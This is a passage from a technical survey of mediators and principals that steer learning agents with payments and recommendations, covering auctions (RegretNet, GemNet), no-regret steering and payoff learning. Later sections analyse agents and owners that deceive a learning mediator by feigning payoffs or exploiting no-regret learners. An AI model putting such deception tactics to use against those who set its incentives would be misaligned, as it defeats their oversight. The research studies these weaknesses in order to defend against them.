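The second test was the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other's. Their total reward would be higher if each collected only its own colour, but agents that learn independently collect both. The principal sees their actions, recommends a move to each at every step, and pays them for following its advice. It aims to maximise their total reward while paying as little as possible.

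With two agents, making good behaviour an equilibrium is not enough. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each agent 2, mutual cooperation gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If the principal pays each agent 1 for mutual cooperation, cooperating becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, and learning agents may end up there. If the principal also promises 2 to an agent that cooperates alone, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other agent does. The principal doesn't have to pay this 2 when both cooperate.

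These payments again leave no safety margin, because an agent gets 4 from either action if the other agent cooperates and 2 from either action if the other agent defects.

In the Coin Game, the exact payments would depend on everything the other agent might do for the rest of the game, so the researchers trained the principal as if each agent followed either all of its recommendations or none of them. They then fixed the principal's policy and trained two new agents independently from scratch. The principal had no access to the new agents' estimates.

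On a 7 × 7 grid with 50 steps per game, the new agents earned about as much in total as agents trained to cooperate fully. The principal's payments were just over 30% of the agents' total reward, and the agents followed its advice in 80 to 90% of states. A simpler scheme that paid out the same share of the total reward at every step did much worse, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

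On a 3 × 3 grid with 20 steps, the method appeared to work just as well during training, but the new agents fell short of full cooperation and did no better than under the simpler scheme. If the other agent followed the advice, following it too was about as good as anything else an agent had learned. But against the policy the other agent had learned, agents found ways to earn 5 to 10% more by ignoring the advice. The researchers suspect that assuming only two kinds of behaviour had made the payments too low.

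Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues then raised the payments in each state by 10% of the total reward, which increased the principal's spending by roughly a third. Total reward reached the level of full cooperation, the gain from ignoring the advice fell to about zero, and agents followed the advice around 90% of the time, up from around 80%. The simpler scheme still fell short with the same budget increase. The researchers chose the 10% by hand instead of deriving it from an error bound, so the increase comes with no guarantee.

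Because the agents are new, this tests a frozen mediator while both agents learn at once. The test showed that the payments can work on agents whose values the principal never saw, but it also revealed a failure on the small grid that did not appear in the training results.

Computing an exact best response was infeasible in the Coin Game, so the researchers compared the recommended policy only with policies that the new agents had found. The test therefore cannot rule out a better deviation. The comparison also used each agent's return over a whole game, which could hide states where the advice is bad. An agent that deliberately exploited only those states might gain from them.

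### Penalising lies or ruling them out

Auction designers face the same choice between reducing exploitable errors and ruling them out. Bidders report what the items are worth to them, and the designer wants honesty to be each bidder's best strategy. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) introduced RegretNet, which consists of two neural networks that take all the bids as input. One allocates the items and the other sets each bidder's payment. Training maximises the seller's revenue and penalises any gain from lying.

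The literature calls this gain "regret", in a different sense from regret over a sequence of play. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (2021) writes it for bidder *i* as

E[ maxₓ uᵢ(x, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

where vᵢ is the bidder's true value, *x* is any bid it might make, v₋ᵢ stands for the others' bids, and the average is over all their values. The maximum is inside the average, so the formula lets a bidder tailor its lie to the others' bids. It is therefore at least as large as the exploitability of a bidder that has to bid without seeing them.

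RegretNet's design ensures that no bidder pays more than it said its items were worth, so an honest bidder cannot lose by taking part. Whether honesty is a bidder's best strategy depends on a penalty used in training. In each training step, a second optimiser searches for profitable lies, and training adjusts the auction to make them less profitable. The search may miss the most profitable lie, which then goes unpenalised. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which develops a successor called RegretFormer, notes that the penalty's initial weights and growth rate control the trade-off between revenue and honesty. A designer also has to decide how much gain from lying to tolerate. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) sets the limit at 0.0001 in its version of RegretNet.

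In GemNet (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), a network computes a menu of bundles and prices for each bidder from the other bidders' bids alone. Every menu includes the option of getting nothing and paying nothing. The auction then picks the entry that is best for the bidder according to its own bid. A bidder who lies cannot change its own menu and can only make the auction pick a worse entry from it, so honesty is optimal however badly the network has learned. A bad menu still costs the seller revenue.

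Two bidders' best menu entries may contain the same item. The auction cannot fix this by scaling down what each bidder gets, because each bidder's bid affects the other's choice. With scaling, a bidder could change its own allocation by influencing that choice, and so might gain by lying. Training therefore penalises menus that allocate an item twice, and a second stage raises prices wherever this still happens, until every bidder prefers an entry that the auction can deliver.

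This second stage needs safety margins because it can check only a finite grid of bids, and bidders may bid anything in between. Wang, Jiang and Parkes limit how fast the network's output can change as the bids change, and use this limit to calculate how much a menu entry's value can change between grid points. At each grid point, the best entry has to beat all the others by at least that much, so the bidder's choice stays the same across the bids that grid point covers. This margin comes from a bound on the error, unlike the 10% nudge in the Coin Game.

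A safety margin works only if the bound behind it is correct. Part of the published proof assumes that if a bidder's value for every item rises by some amount *d*, its value for a bundle rises by at most *d*. That is true for a bidder who wants only one item, but the value of a bundle of three can rise by 3*d*. The margin therefore appears too small for bidders who want three or more items, and the auction could still promise an item twice between grid points. Multiplying that part of the margin by the number of items would repair the proof but require larger price changes.

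Wang, Jiang and Parkes compared the two approaches in auctions where bidders' values for each item were random numbers between 0 and 1. The RegretNet column shows the better of the RegretNet and RegretFormer results.

| Bidders, items | GemNet's revenue | RegretNet's revenue | RegretNet's estimated gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2, 5 | 2.310 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
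| 3, 3 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3, 5 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |

In the first three settings, GemNet's revenue is between 0.3% and 5% lower than RegretNet's. (For two bidders and two items, the paper's text gives GemNet's revenue as 0.898, which would narrow the gap in that setting to about 1%.) In the largest setting, GemNet earns 18% more, and this is also where bidders gain most from lying to RegretNet. RegretNet's revenue figures may be too high, because they assume honest bids even though bidders can gain by lying. The estimated gains from lying are lower bounds.

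GemNet's guarantee also takes a lot of computation. For two bidders and two items, the most direct way of checking 10,000 grid points would take about 2.7 hours per point, which adds up to more than three years if the points are checked one after another. Wang, Jiang and Parkes reduced this to roughly an hour, mainly by skipping points where the trained menus were already compatible and options that no bidder would choose. But the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

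Older systems achieve exact honesty more easily by restricting themselves to a family of auctions that economists have proved honest. The best of them in these tests earned 2.80 with three bidders and five items, about 10% less than GemNet. All these guarantees cover only a single bidder lying about its values in a single auction.

### When a margin is free

Nudging is expensive because the principal pays the extra amount every time an agent complies. A margin can also lower the total payoff under an acting mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma with a "sacrifice" action, the second agent's margin of 0.2 lowers the group's total payoff from 4.5 to 4.4 in every round, even though both agents do what the mediator wants.

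If a safety margin changes only what the mediator does after a deviation, it doesn't lower payoffs while every agent commits. In the three-agent public good game that Ivanov and colleagues used in 2023, the limit on the mediator's probability of contributing for a pair is 0.75. If the mediator aimed for 0.70 instead, an agent would get only 0.93 by staying out, compared with 1 by joining. When all three commit, the mediator contributes for everyone and never uses this probability, so the margin doesn't affect their payoffs. An error of 0.024, like the one in the trained mediator, would raise the probability to 0.724 and the payoff from staying out to about 0.97, which is still less than the payoff from joining.

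The same reasoning applies to payments. In the prisoner's dilemma with payments, raising the payment promised to a lone cooperator from 2 to 2.5 costs the principal nothing as long as both agents cooperate, whereas raising the payment for mutual cooperation costs it money every time they do.

Training alone will not produce the free margin, because the mediator's objective pushes the probability back up to the limit. A designer could prevent this by tightening the encouragement constraint so that joining has to beat staying out by a fixed amount.

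The margin lowers the group's payoff only when agents are absent by accident. At the commitment rate in the published experiment, exactly one of the three agents is missing in about 21% of rounds. Lowering the probability from 0.75 to 0.70 reduces the group's total payoff by 0.1 in each of those rounds. Averaged over all rounds, the loss is about 0.02 per round, less than 1% of the total. Lowering the probability to zero would create the largest possible margin, since an agent that stayed out would get nothing from the others. But a single accidental absence would end all cooperation for that round, reducing the total payoff by about 0.3 per round on average.

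## Steering agents that learn without regret

A mediator that promises to reward a lone cooperator avoids paying only while nobody defects, and agents that are still learning sometimes do. Its total payment depends on how often they make this mistake. Theorists bound the number of mistakes by assuming that the agents have low regret.

### Regret

An agent's regret after *T* rounds compares what it earned with what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

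Regᵢ(T) = maxₓ Σₜ uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ(t)) − Σₜ uᵢ(a(t))

Here a(t) is the combination of actions the agents chose in round *t*, and a₋ᵢ(t) is the same combination without agent *i*'s action. Any payments a mediator offers count as part of the payoff.

The stag hunt makes a convenient example. Two hunters each choose between stag, which they can only catch together, and hare, which each can catch alone. Yorulmaz and Başar use these payoffs in one of their experiments:

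| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Suppose that over ten rounds the second hunter chooses stag six times and hare four times. The first hunter would have earned 6 by always choosing stag and 6 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.6 by always choosing hare. If it mixed the two and earned 6.3, its regret is 0.3, or 0.03 per round. A hunter that matched the other's choice every time would have earned 8.4, so its regret would be negative.

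An agent learns "without regret" if its regret per round approaches zero as the game goes on. Standard learning methods keep total regret after T rounds to around √T, whatever the other agents do. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

No-regret learning is a fairly weak assumption, which is why it is a popular model of learning agents. The agents don't have to know the game, use the same algorithm, or compute an equilibrium, which is impractical in large games. The results in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), for example, hold for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But regret is measured with the others' moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for how they, or a mediator, would have reacted if the agent had behaved differently.

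Low regret does not guarantee a good outcome. Two hunters who always choose hare have zero regret, since either would get 0 instead of 0.6 by switching to stag alone. In a similar stag hunt, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) show learning agents settling on hare from three of four starting points. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, their paper, examines whether a mediator can move such agents to the better equilibrium without paying them forever.

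### A bonus and compensation

The mediator in this problem knows the game and a limit on the agents' regret. It watches them play and can promise non-negative payments that depend on what they do. It succeeds if the agents' behaviour approaches a target equilibrium while the average payment per round approaches zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a mediator with a fixed total budget cannot always steer agents that learn without regret. In their example, two agents can coordinate on action A or action B, and the mediator wants B. The agents choose A whenever that is an equilibrium given the current payments. To break that equilibrium, the mediator must promise more than 1/2 for some other combination of actions, and the agents then choose that combination and collect the payment. With a budget of 100, the mediator can do this at most 200 times, after which the agents choose A forever. Their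 regret stays low because it can only grow in those 200 rounds.

The total budget therefore has to grow with the number of rounds, but it can grow more slowly. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and agents choose their actions simultaneously. The payment rule that Zhang and colleagues propose is then

- pᵢ = 0 if agent *i* does not play its part in the target;
- pᵢ = α if every agent plays its part;
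- pᵢ = 1 + α if agent *i* plays its part but at least one other agent does not.

The 1 is compensation and comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz's work on payments. An agent that plays its target action gets at least 1 when another agent deviates, and no other action can give it more than 1. The small bonus α breaks ties, so playing the target is strictly better whatever the others do.

With α = 0.1, the rule changes the first hunter's payoffs as follows:

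| First hunter's choice | if the other chooses stag | if the other chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, without payments | 1 | 0 |
| Stag, with payments | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hare | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Stag is now better by 0.4 or 0.5. Every time a hunter chooses hare, it falls at least 0.4 further behind what it would have earned by always choosing stag. A hunter whose regret after a million rounds is at most 1,000 can therefore have chosen hare at most 2,500 times. The mediator compensates the other hunter only in those rounds, which averages at most 0.0025 per round, and pays a bonus of up to 0.1 on top. The bonus isn't necessary in this game. Without it, stag is still better by at least 0.3, and the average payment to each hunter is at most about 0.0033.

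In other games, an agent may have an alternative that is just as good as its part in the target, so α is the only margin. The number of deviations is at most the agents' total regret divided by α. If *r* is their combined regret per round, the average payment is at most about α + r/α. Camara and colleagues found the same trade-off for margins, so the best α is again √r. If total regret grows like √T, the average payment and the gap between actual and intended outcomes both shrink like T^(−1/4).

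The bound on the average payment falls slowly. For two agents with a regret limit of √T, the full bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds, and reducing it to 0.018 takes ten thousand times as many rounds. The bound on total payments keeps growing, on the order of T^(3/4).

Payments can shrink to zero only if the target is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so each agent's regret would grow unless the mediator kept paying it about 5 per round. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) shows that in two-player games, neither information alone nor information combined with vanishing payments is enough to steer agents to every combination of actions. It also derives a minimum for the constant payment per round. The paper proposes giving the agents information once,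 before the repeated game starts, which speeds up steering by a constant factor with high probability.

Payments alone can fail to steer agents to a target that requires them to randomise, even if the target is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting the mediator recommend actions as well. In the game of chicken, for instance, the mediator would apply the payment rule to whether each driver follows its recommendations. Obeying the mediator is a single fixed strategy, so if the payments make it always the better choice, an agent with low regret has to obey nearly all the time. Without payments, obedience is still an equilibrium, but the drivers may never learn it.

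### When the mediator sees only what happened

In games with several moves, a strategy includes what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same T^(−1/4) rates with a fixed cap on each round's payment if the mediator sees complete strategies. If the mediator sees only the moves the agents made, no fixed cap works in every game.

Their proof uses a stag hunt with *n* hunters. In each round, chance selects one of *n* + 1 equally likely events. In *n* of these, a hunter is alone and gets 1/2 for choosing hare and nothing for stag. In the remaining event, the hunters choose in turn, starting with a random one. If all choose stag, each gets 1, but as soon as anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and nobody gets anything. A hunter doesn't know which event has occurred when it chooses.

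The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose stag, but choosing hare is also an equilibrium. Suppose everyone chooses hare and the mediator wants one hunter to switch. That hunter would lose 1/2 whenever it is alone, so the mediator has to make up for this loss. It can do so in two ways:

- It can pay the hunter for choosing stag when alone. A payment of 1/2 is enough, but hunters also choose stag when alone in the good equilibrium, so the mediator would have to keep paying.
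- It can pay the hunter when it starts a joint hunt with stag and the next hunter chooses hare. This never happens in the good equilibrium, so the promise would cost nothing there. But a given hunter starts a joint hunt only 1/*n* as often as it is alone, so the payment has to be *n*/2.

Any fixed cap is therefore too low when there are enough hunters. For a cap of 5, the proof uses 20 hunters. These hunters have no regret at all. They choose hare whenever that is an equilibrium given the payments, and otherwise play another equilibrium.

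Steering becomes possible again if the largest payment can grow with the number of rounds, *T*. The mediator pays every agent α if all the moves it saw followed the target. If any agent deviated, the mediator pays a larger amount *P* to each agent that did not. Zhang and colleagues let *P* grow like T^(1/8) and α shrink like T^(−1/8). The gap between actual and intended outcomes shrinks like T^(−1/4), but the average payment shrinks only like T^(−1/8), so halving the bound on that payment takes 256 times as many rounds. For a game with just four possible endings and a regret limit of √T, the bound falls below 0.1 only after 10¹⁷ rounds.

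Zhang and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, and their experiments went much better than the bound suggests. They tested the method on three-player poker with a tiny deck, a smuggling game, a small version of Battleship and a ride-sharing game, keeping *P* fixed and adjusting α during play. In most cases a *P* of 8 or less brought the agents to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, and larger values worked faster but cost more. The agents all used CFR+, a standard algorithm for reducing regret, so they did not hold out for payments as the hunters in the proof do.

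### Paying agents to learn what they want

The payment rule for simultaneous moves uses the target and the range of the payoffs, but not the payoffs themselves. The mediator still has to know that its target is an equilibrium. If it is mistaken and an agent can gain 0.05 by leaving the target, a bonus of 0.1 keeps the agent there, but a bonus of 0.04 does not. Because the bonus has to shrink to zero, any fixed error in the mediator's model of the game eventually exceeds it.

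Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, show how a mediator can learn the payoffs instead. It sends agents signals, pays them according to their actions and observes how they respond. The method treats learning as a zero-sum game in which the mediator chooses payments to minimise what the agents get. The mediator can estimate everyone's payoffs to any accuracy in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, whatever low-regret algorithms the agents use. It can then use the estimates to steer the agents to an equilibrium.

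Yorulmaz and Başar use a different test, which is easiest to follow with a single agent. Suppose the agent's best action is worth 0.7 to it and another action 0.3, but the mediator knows neither number. The mediator pays the agent only for taking the second action. If the payment exceeds the 0.4 gap, that action becomes the best one, and an agent with low regret will choose it most of the time.

The mediator first tries payments of 0.25 and 0.75, in separate tests of 256 rounds. Suppose the agent's regret in a test is at most the square root of the test's length, which is 16. A payment of 0.75 makes the second action better by 0.35, so the agent can choose another action in at most 45 rounds. Because the agent chose the paid action more than three-quarters of the time, the mediator concludes that the gap is at most about 0.83, allowing for error. A payment of 0.25 leaves the second action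 worse by only 0.15, so the agent might still choose it often enough to make the test inconclusive. At least one of the two payments is far enough from the gap to give a clear answer. The mediator then repeats the procedure on the narrower range with longer tests.

When there are several agents, the mediator tests one at a time and keeps the others' actions fixed by paying each of them 2 for taking a specified action. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so with the payment, that action is worth at least 1 more than any other. In games with several moves, the mediator also has to wait until play reaches the decision being tested, so testing decisions that rarely arise takes many more rounds.

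These tests reveal only the differences between an agent's payoffs for its own actions. If an agent gets an extra 0.2 whenever another agent chooses stag, regardless of its own action, the extra payoff does not affect its choices, so the mediator cannot detect it. The mediator does not need to, because the differences determine the equilibria.

Both methods need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² to reach accuracy ε, which is essentially the best possible, but they differ in how this number grows with the size of the game. For two agents with ten actions each, the bounds that Yorulmaz and Başar compare are about 2 × 10¹³/ε² for the earlier method and 800/ε² for their own, ignoring constants. Their method also covers games with several moves, which the earlier one does not.

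### Separate regret in every context

Both methods rely on a stronger assumption than ordinary low regret. Before each round, the mediator shows every agent a label called a context, and each test has its own context. Yorulmaz and Başar assume that an agent keeps a separate learning record for every context and has low regret within each one.

The tests would not work if the agent were only guaranteed to have low regret overall. An agent whose total regret may reach 1,000 after a million rounds could choose the wrong action in all 256 rounds of the test with a payment of 0.75. That would add only about 90 to its regret, so it could do the same in ten more such tests. The mediator would draw false conclusions from all of them, even though the agent met the usual definition of learning without regret.

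The assumption also requires the agent to start learning from scratch whenever the mediator introduces a new context. An agent that pools its experience across contexts might carry over habits from a test with different payments. Yorulmaz and Başar leave it to later work to replace this assumption with a more standard one.

### Learning and steering at the same time

Yorulmaz and Başar combine the tests with steering in an algorithm called Learn-Compute-Steer. The mediator knows the rules, the probabilities of chance events and its own objective, but not the agents' payoffs. It sees only what happens in each round. It tries to steer the agents to the extensive-form correlated equilibrium that is best for its objective. In such an equilibrium, the mediator secretly draws a complete plan for every agent and reveals each recommendation when the agent reaches the decision it applies to, and no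 agent can gain by disobeying.

The algorithm does three things:

1. **Learn.** The mediator spends about T^(3/4) of the *T* rounds on payment tests, which is 3% of a million rounds. Each time it has estimated all the payoff differences it needs, it starts again with twice the accuracy.
2. **Compute.** In every round, one learning procedure looks for recommendations that serve the mediator's objective, while a second looks for deviations that would be profitable according to the current estimates. The first incurs a penalty for any that the second finds. The mediator uses the average of all the recommendation plans so far.
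3. **Steer.** In the other rounds, the mediator makes recommendations and pays a bonus α = T^(−1/8) to everyone if all obey. If someone disobeys, it pays P = 8nT^(1/8) to each agent that obeyed.

With two agents and a million rounds, the bonus is about 0.18 and the compensation is about 90, in a game where no payoff is above 1.

Yorulmaz and Başar prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, both the gap between what agents do and what the mediator wants them to do and the shortfall in the mediator's objective compared with the best equilibrium shrink like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. The average payment shrinks more slowly, like T^(−1/8). Multiplying the number of rounds by ten thousand therefore divides the first two bounds by ten, but the payment bound by only about three.

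Accuracy improves with the square root of the number of test rounds, so T^(3/4) of them leave errors of order T^(−3/8). The rate of disobedience scales with the error divided by the bonus that has to outweigh it, so a bonus of order T^(−1/8) gives a rate of order T^(−1/4). Each act of disobedience can cost the mediator a compensation payment of order T^(1/8), so the average payment is of order T^(−1/8), the same as the bonus. The test rounds are also expensive, but they make up only a T^(−1/4) share of all rounds.

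The first experiment consisted of 20 runs of the stag hunt with the payoffs above. The hunters learned to obey almost immediately, but the mediator's early recommendations were close to random, so the hunters initially moved towards choosing stag half the time. As the mediator's computation improved, its recommendations and the hunters' choices moved towards stag. The second experiment consisted of ten runs of two-player Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. After some initial fluctuation, both gaps and the average payments fell over 50,000 steering rounds.

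The published curves cover only steering rounds, so they leave out what the mediator paid during its tests. In both experiments, the agents used CFR+ while the mediator steered them. Yorulmaz and Başar point out that the stag hunt is also an easy case, because the mediator's target outcome is already an equilibrium in which any hunter who deviates alone does strictly worse.

Larger games would be much harder because the method estimates payoff differences for every combination of complete plans. If two agents each have ten decisions with two options each, there are more than a million combinations, and the mediator may have to test many decisions within each one.

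### Whom the guarantee covers

These guarantees hold even if the agents use different algorithms or coordinate to hold out for payments, as the agents in the impossibility proofs do, provided that each keeps its regret low. The mediator must know a limit on that regret because it uses this limit to set the payments or the length of the tests. In Learn-Compute-Steer, each agent must also keep its regret low within every context.

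The payment rules don't enforce these conditions. Suppose one hunter always chooses hare while the other chooses stag. Under the first payment rule, the mediator pays the second hunter 1 + α in every round, so the average payment never falls. The first hunter gets 0.7 per round but could get 1 + α by choosing stag, so its regret grows without limit. If it does this on purpose and gains nothing elsewhere, it is sabotaging the mediator. Two agents that shared the compensation could have a better reason to do the same.

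A mediator that knows the payoffs and sees every action could calculate the first hunter's regret and stop paying. The rules that Zhang and colleagues analyse include no such check, because they assume in their proofs that the regret stays low.

The low-regret assumption is also more plausible for learning software than for its owner. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* studies owners who let low-regret programs play for them but can promise payments to one another's programs. The paper calls a game stable if making no payments is an equilibrium among the owners. In an unstable game, an owner's payments could change the incentives a mediator relies on, even though every program still has low regret.

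A mediator that has to learn the agents' payoffs cannot independently check their regret, because calculating regret requires those payoffs, which the mediator inferred by assuming that regret was low. For example, an agent whose payoffs for two actions differ by 0.4 can respond to every test as if they differed by 0.8. The mediator cannot distinguish this agent from an honest one whose payoffs differ by 0.8.

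## Agents that manipulate what the mediator learns

If a mediator infers payoffs from behaviour, an agent can profit by behaving as if its payoffs were different. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 0.2 per round for 1,000 rounds, and that a mediator unaware of this cost looks for a payment the agent will accept. The mediator starts by offering 0, raises the offer by 0.1 after every ten refusals, and keeps it fixed once the agent accepts.

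An agent that accepts 0.3, the first offer above its cost, refuses 30 times and then earns 0.1 in each of the other 970 rounds, or 97 in total. An agent that waits for 0.8 refuses 80 times and then earns 0.6 in each of the other 920 rounds, or 552 in total. The mediator pays the first agent 291 in total and the second 736.

The patient agent still has low regret. If it had accepted every offer the mediator actually made, it would have earned 564, only 12 more than it did. The usual limit on regret, √T, is about 32 here, so the agent could even wait for an offer of 1 and earn 720, with a regret of 25. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that uses this freedom by setting itself a regret budget and acting against the other side's attempts to explore, as long as its total regret stays within the budget.

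### Counting the mediator's reactions

Regret is so low in this example because the formula holds the offers fixed. In reality, an agent that accepted from the first round would have got an offer of 0 forever and lost 200. Policy regret corrects for this by counting how the mediator would have reacted:

PolRegᵢ(T) = max_π Rᵢ(π) − Rᵢ(actual)

Here Rᵢ(π) is the total that agent *i* would have earned by following plan π from the first round, with the mediator responding to that plan. Policy regret depends on which plans the comparison includes. Suppose every plan has the form "accept any offer of at least *x*" and the mediator never offers more than 0.8. The best plan is then to wait for 0.8, so the patient agent has no policy regret. The agent that accepted 0.3 has a policy regret of 455, although its ordinary regret is below zero. An agent that tries to reduce its policy regret is therefore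 forward-looking, and will manipulate the mediator whenever doing so increases its total earnings.

The same correction helps in judging the mediator. Podimata defines Stackelberg regret, which compares a decision-maker's results with what the best fixed rule would have achieved if the agents had responded to that rule. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 1 to the mediator. A fixed offer of 0.3 would have earned the mediator 700 with an agent that accepts any offer above its cost. The mediator earns only 184 against the patient agent, so its Stackelberg regret is 516.

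Yorulmaz and Başar's guarantee for their payment tests requires the agent to have low regret within every context. Suppose each level of the offer is a separate context that lasts *n* rounds, and the agent's regret in it can be at most √n. If the agent refuses throughout, its regret is *n* times the profit it could have made per round, so it can refuse throughout only if that profit is at most 1/√n. With ten rounds per offer, the limit is 0.32. The agent can refuse 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 throughout, accept 0.6 and earn 376, almost four times as much as the agent that accepted 0.3. With 1,000 rounds per offer, the limit is 0.03, and the agent has to accept 0.3 in most rounds.

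Long tests therefore close the gap as long as the condition holds, but a patient agent has no reason to satisfy it. An agent's owner can also get around the condition without changing the learning software. If the owner enters 0.75 as the cost of cooperating, the software will refuse everything below 0.8 and have no regret in any context, measured by that cost.

### Owners who mislead their own software

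Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study this kind of misreporting. In their model, each user enters private information, such as a production cost, into a program that then plays a game repeatedly on the user's behalf. Every program uses a no-regret learning algorithm, with payoffs calculated from that information. The users therefore play a second game, in which each chooses what to tell their program.

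In one example, two firms each decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit actually costs 1/2 to make. The programs settle on the equilibrium for the costs the firms declare. Kolumbus and Nisan give both firms' profits when both are honest or both lie, and the first firm's profit when it lies alone. The rest of the table follows from their formulas.

| Declared costs | Outputs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
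|---|---|---|---|
| Both declare 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| First declares 3/8, second declares 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both declare 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own program produce too much, which would lower the firm's profit if the other program's output stayed the same. But the other program responds by producing less, and the firm gains overall. Both firms have this incentive, and in the equilibrium between the users, both lie and earn 28% less profit than if both had been honest.

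Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the problem is widespread. If one player has a dominant strategy but could do better by committing to a different one and letting the others respond, that player gains by misinforming its program, provided the player can misreport enough about its payoffs. They also report that users have a reason to lie to their programs in second-price auctions but not in first-price auctions, even though honest bidding is optimal for someone who bids in person in a second-price auction.

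A mediator that measured the programs' regret would detect no problem in any of these cases. The mediator that Ivanov and colleagues trained could have the same weakness. Its critic learns from the agents' rewards, so an agent cannot get better terms just by acting as though it were better off outside the coalition. But its owner could get it better terms by entering false rewards.

### Imitating a different agent

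Theorists usually model this kind of deception as a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, which may be randomized, and a follower sees it and plays a best response. A mediator that first learns what an agent wants and then settles on a policy is a leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs. Most methods for learning those payoffs assume the follower responds honestly.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in which a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. A poacher who is caught loses 1. A type-A poacher gets 3 for a successful attack on area 1 and 1/3 for one on area 2, while a type-B poacher gets 1 for either. The ranger gets 1 for stopping an attack on area 1 and 0.99 for stopping one on area 2, and loses 1 if it patrols the wrong area.

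Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then averages 0 wherever it attacks. On the usual assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the poacher attacks area 1, and the ranger averages 0.5. Against type B, the ranger splits its time equally and averages 0. A type-A poacher can gain by responding to every test as type B would. The ranger then splits its time equally, and the poacher attacks area 1. This raises the poacher's average from 0 to 1 and lowers the ranger's from 0.5 to 0.

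The ranger can remove this temptation with almost no loss. When a poacher appears to be type B, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so a real type-B poacher prefers to attack area 2. A type-A poacher imitating type B would also have to attack area 2, for a payoff of about −0.33, so it prefers to be honest. The ranger's payoff against type B falls by only 0.005. If both types are equally likely, the ranger averages 0.2475, just below the 0.25 it would get if poachers never lied.

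This defence needs a list of the possible types and their probabilities, and it takes a lot of computation in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal plan is intractable in general. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise over strategies for each apparent type and considers only plans that make honesty every follower's best option.

Deception can also help the leader. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If the follower convinces the leader that it likes mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating. The follower then has to cooperate too to keep up the pretence, so both get −1 instead of −2. This deception isn't exploitation, because it leaves neither player worse off.

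In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) drop the list of types and let the follower imitate any payoffs. Their example amounts to dividing a surplus of 1 with a follower that can walk away. Suppose walking away is worth 0.1 to the follower. A leader that knows this keeps 0.9 and leaves the follower 0.1. If the follower behaves as though walking away were worth 0.9, the leader keeps only 0.1 and the follower gets the rest. A mediator faces the same problem when it has to make joining at least as attractive as staying out, because an agent gains by exaggerating the value of its outside option.

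Their main theorem shows that such a follower can make the leader settle on an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The follower's basic method is to threaten to respond to any other strategy in the way that hurts the leader most.

Some patterns of response don't fit any set of payoffs, but checking the follower's responses for consistency gives the leader no protection against this. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always construct, in polynomial time, false payoffs that lead to the same outcome.

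The follower may be weaker in practice than the theorem suggests. The theorem leaves out what the follower loses by giving false responses while the leader is learning, such as the profit the patient agent gave up during its 80 refusals. The follower must also know the leader's payoffs and keep acting on its own false payoffs after the learning phase.

### A mediator that never stops learning

Some mediators keep adjusting throughout the game. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how a player can exploit an opponent that it knows is using a no-regret learning algorithm. Below, the learner is the mediator and the player exploiting it is an agent.

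Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the agent can get almost as much per round as it would as the leader in a Stackelberg game. It can do this by repeatedly playing its best leading strategy, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly best for the mediator. Since the mediator has low regret, it must give that response in nearly every round. The patient agent similarly refuses every offer below 0.8, and the mediator learns to treat this refusal as a commitment even though the agent never announces one.

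An agent can sometimes do even better against a mean-based learner, which nearly always picks the option with the best total record so far. Several standard methods are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights and EXP3. Deng and colleagues use the game below to show this weakness. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the mediator's. Their version has a small positive number in place of 0.1.

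| Agent's action | Mediator plays Left | Mediator plays Mid | Mediator plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
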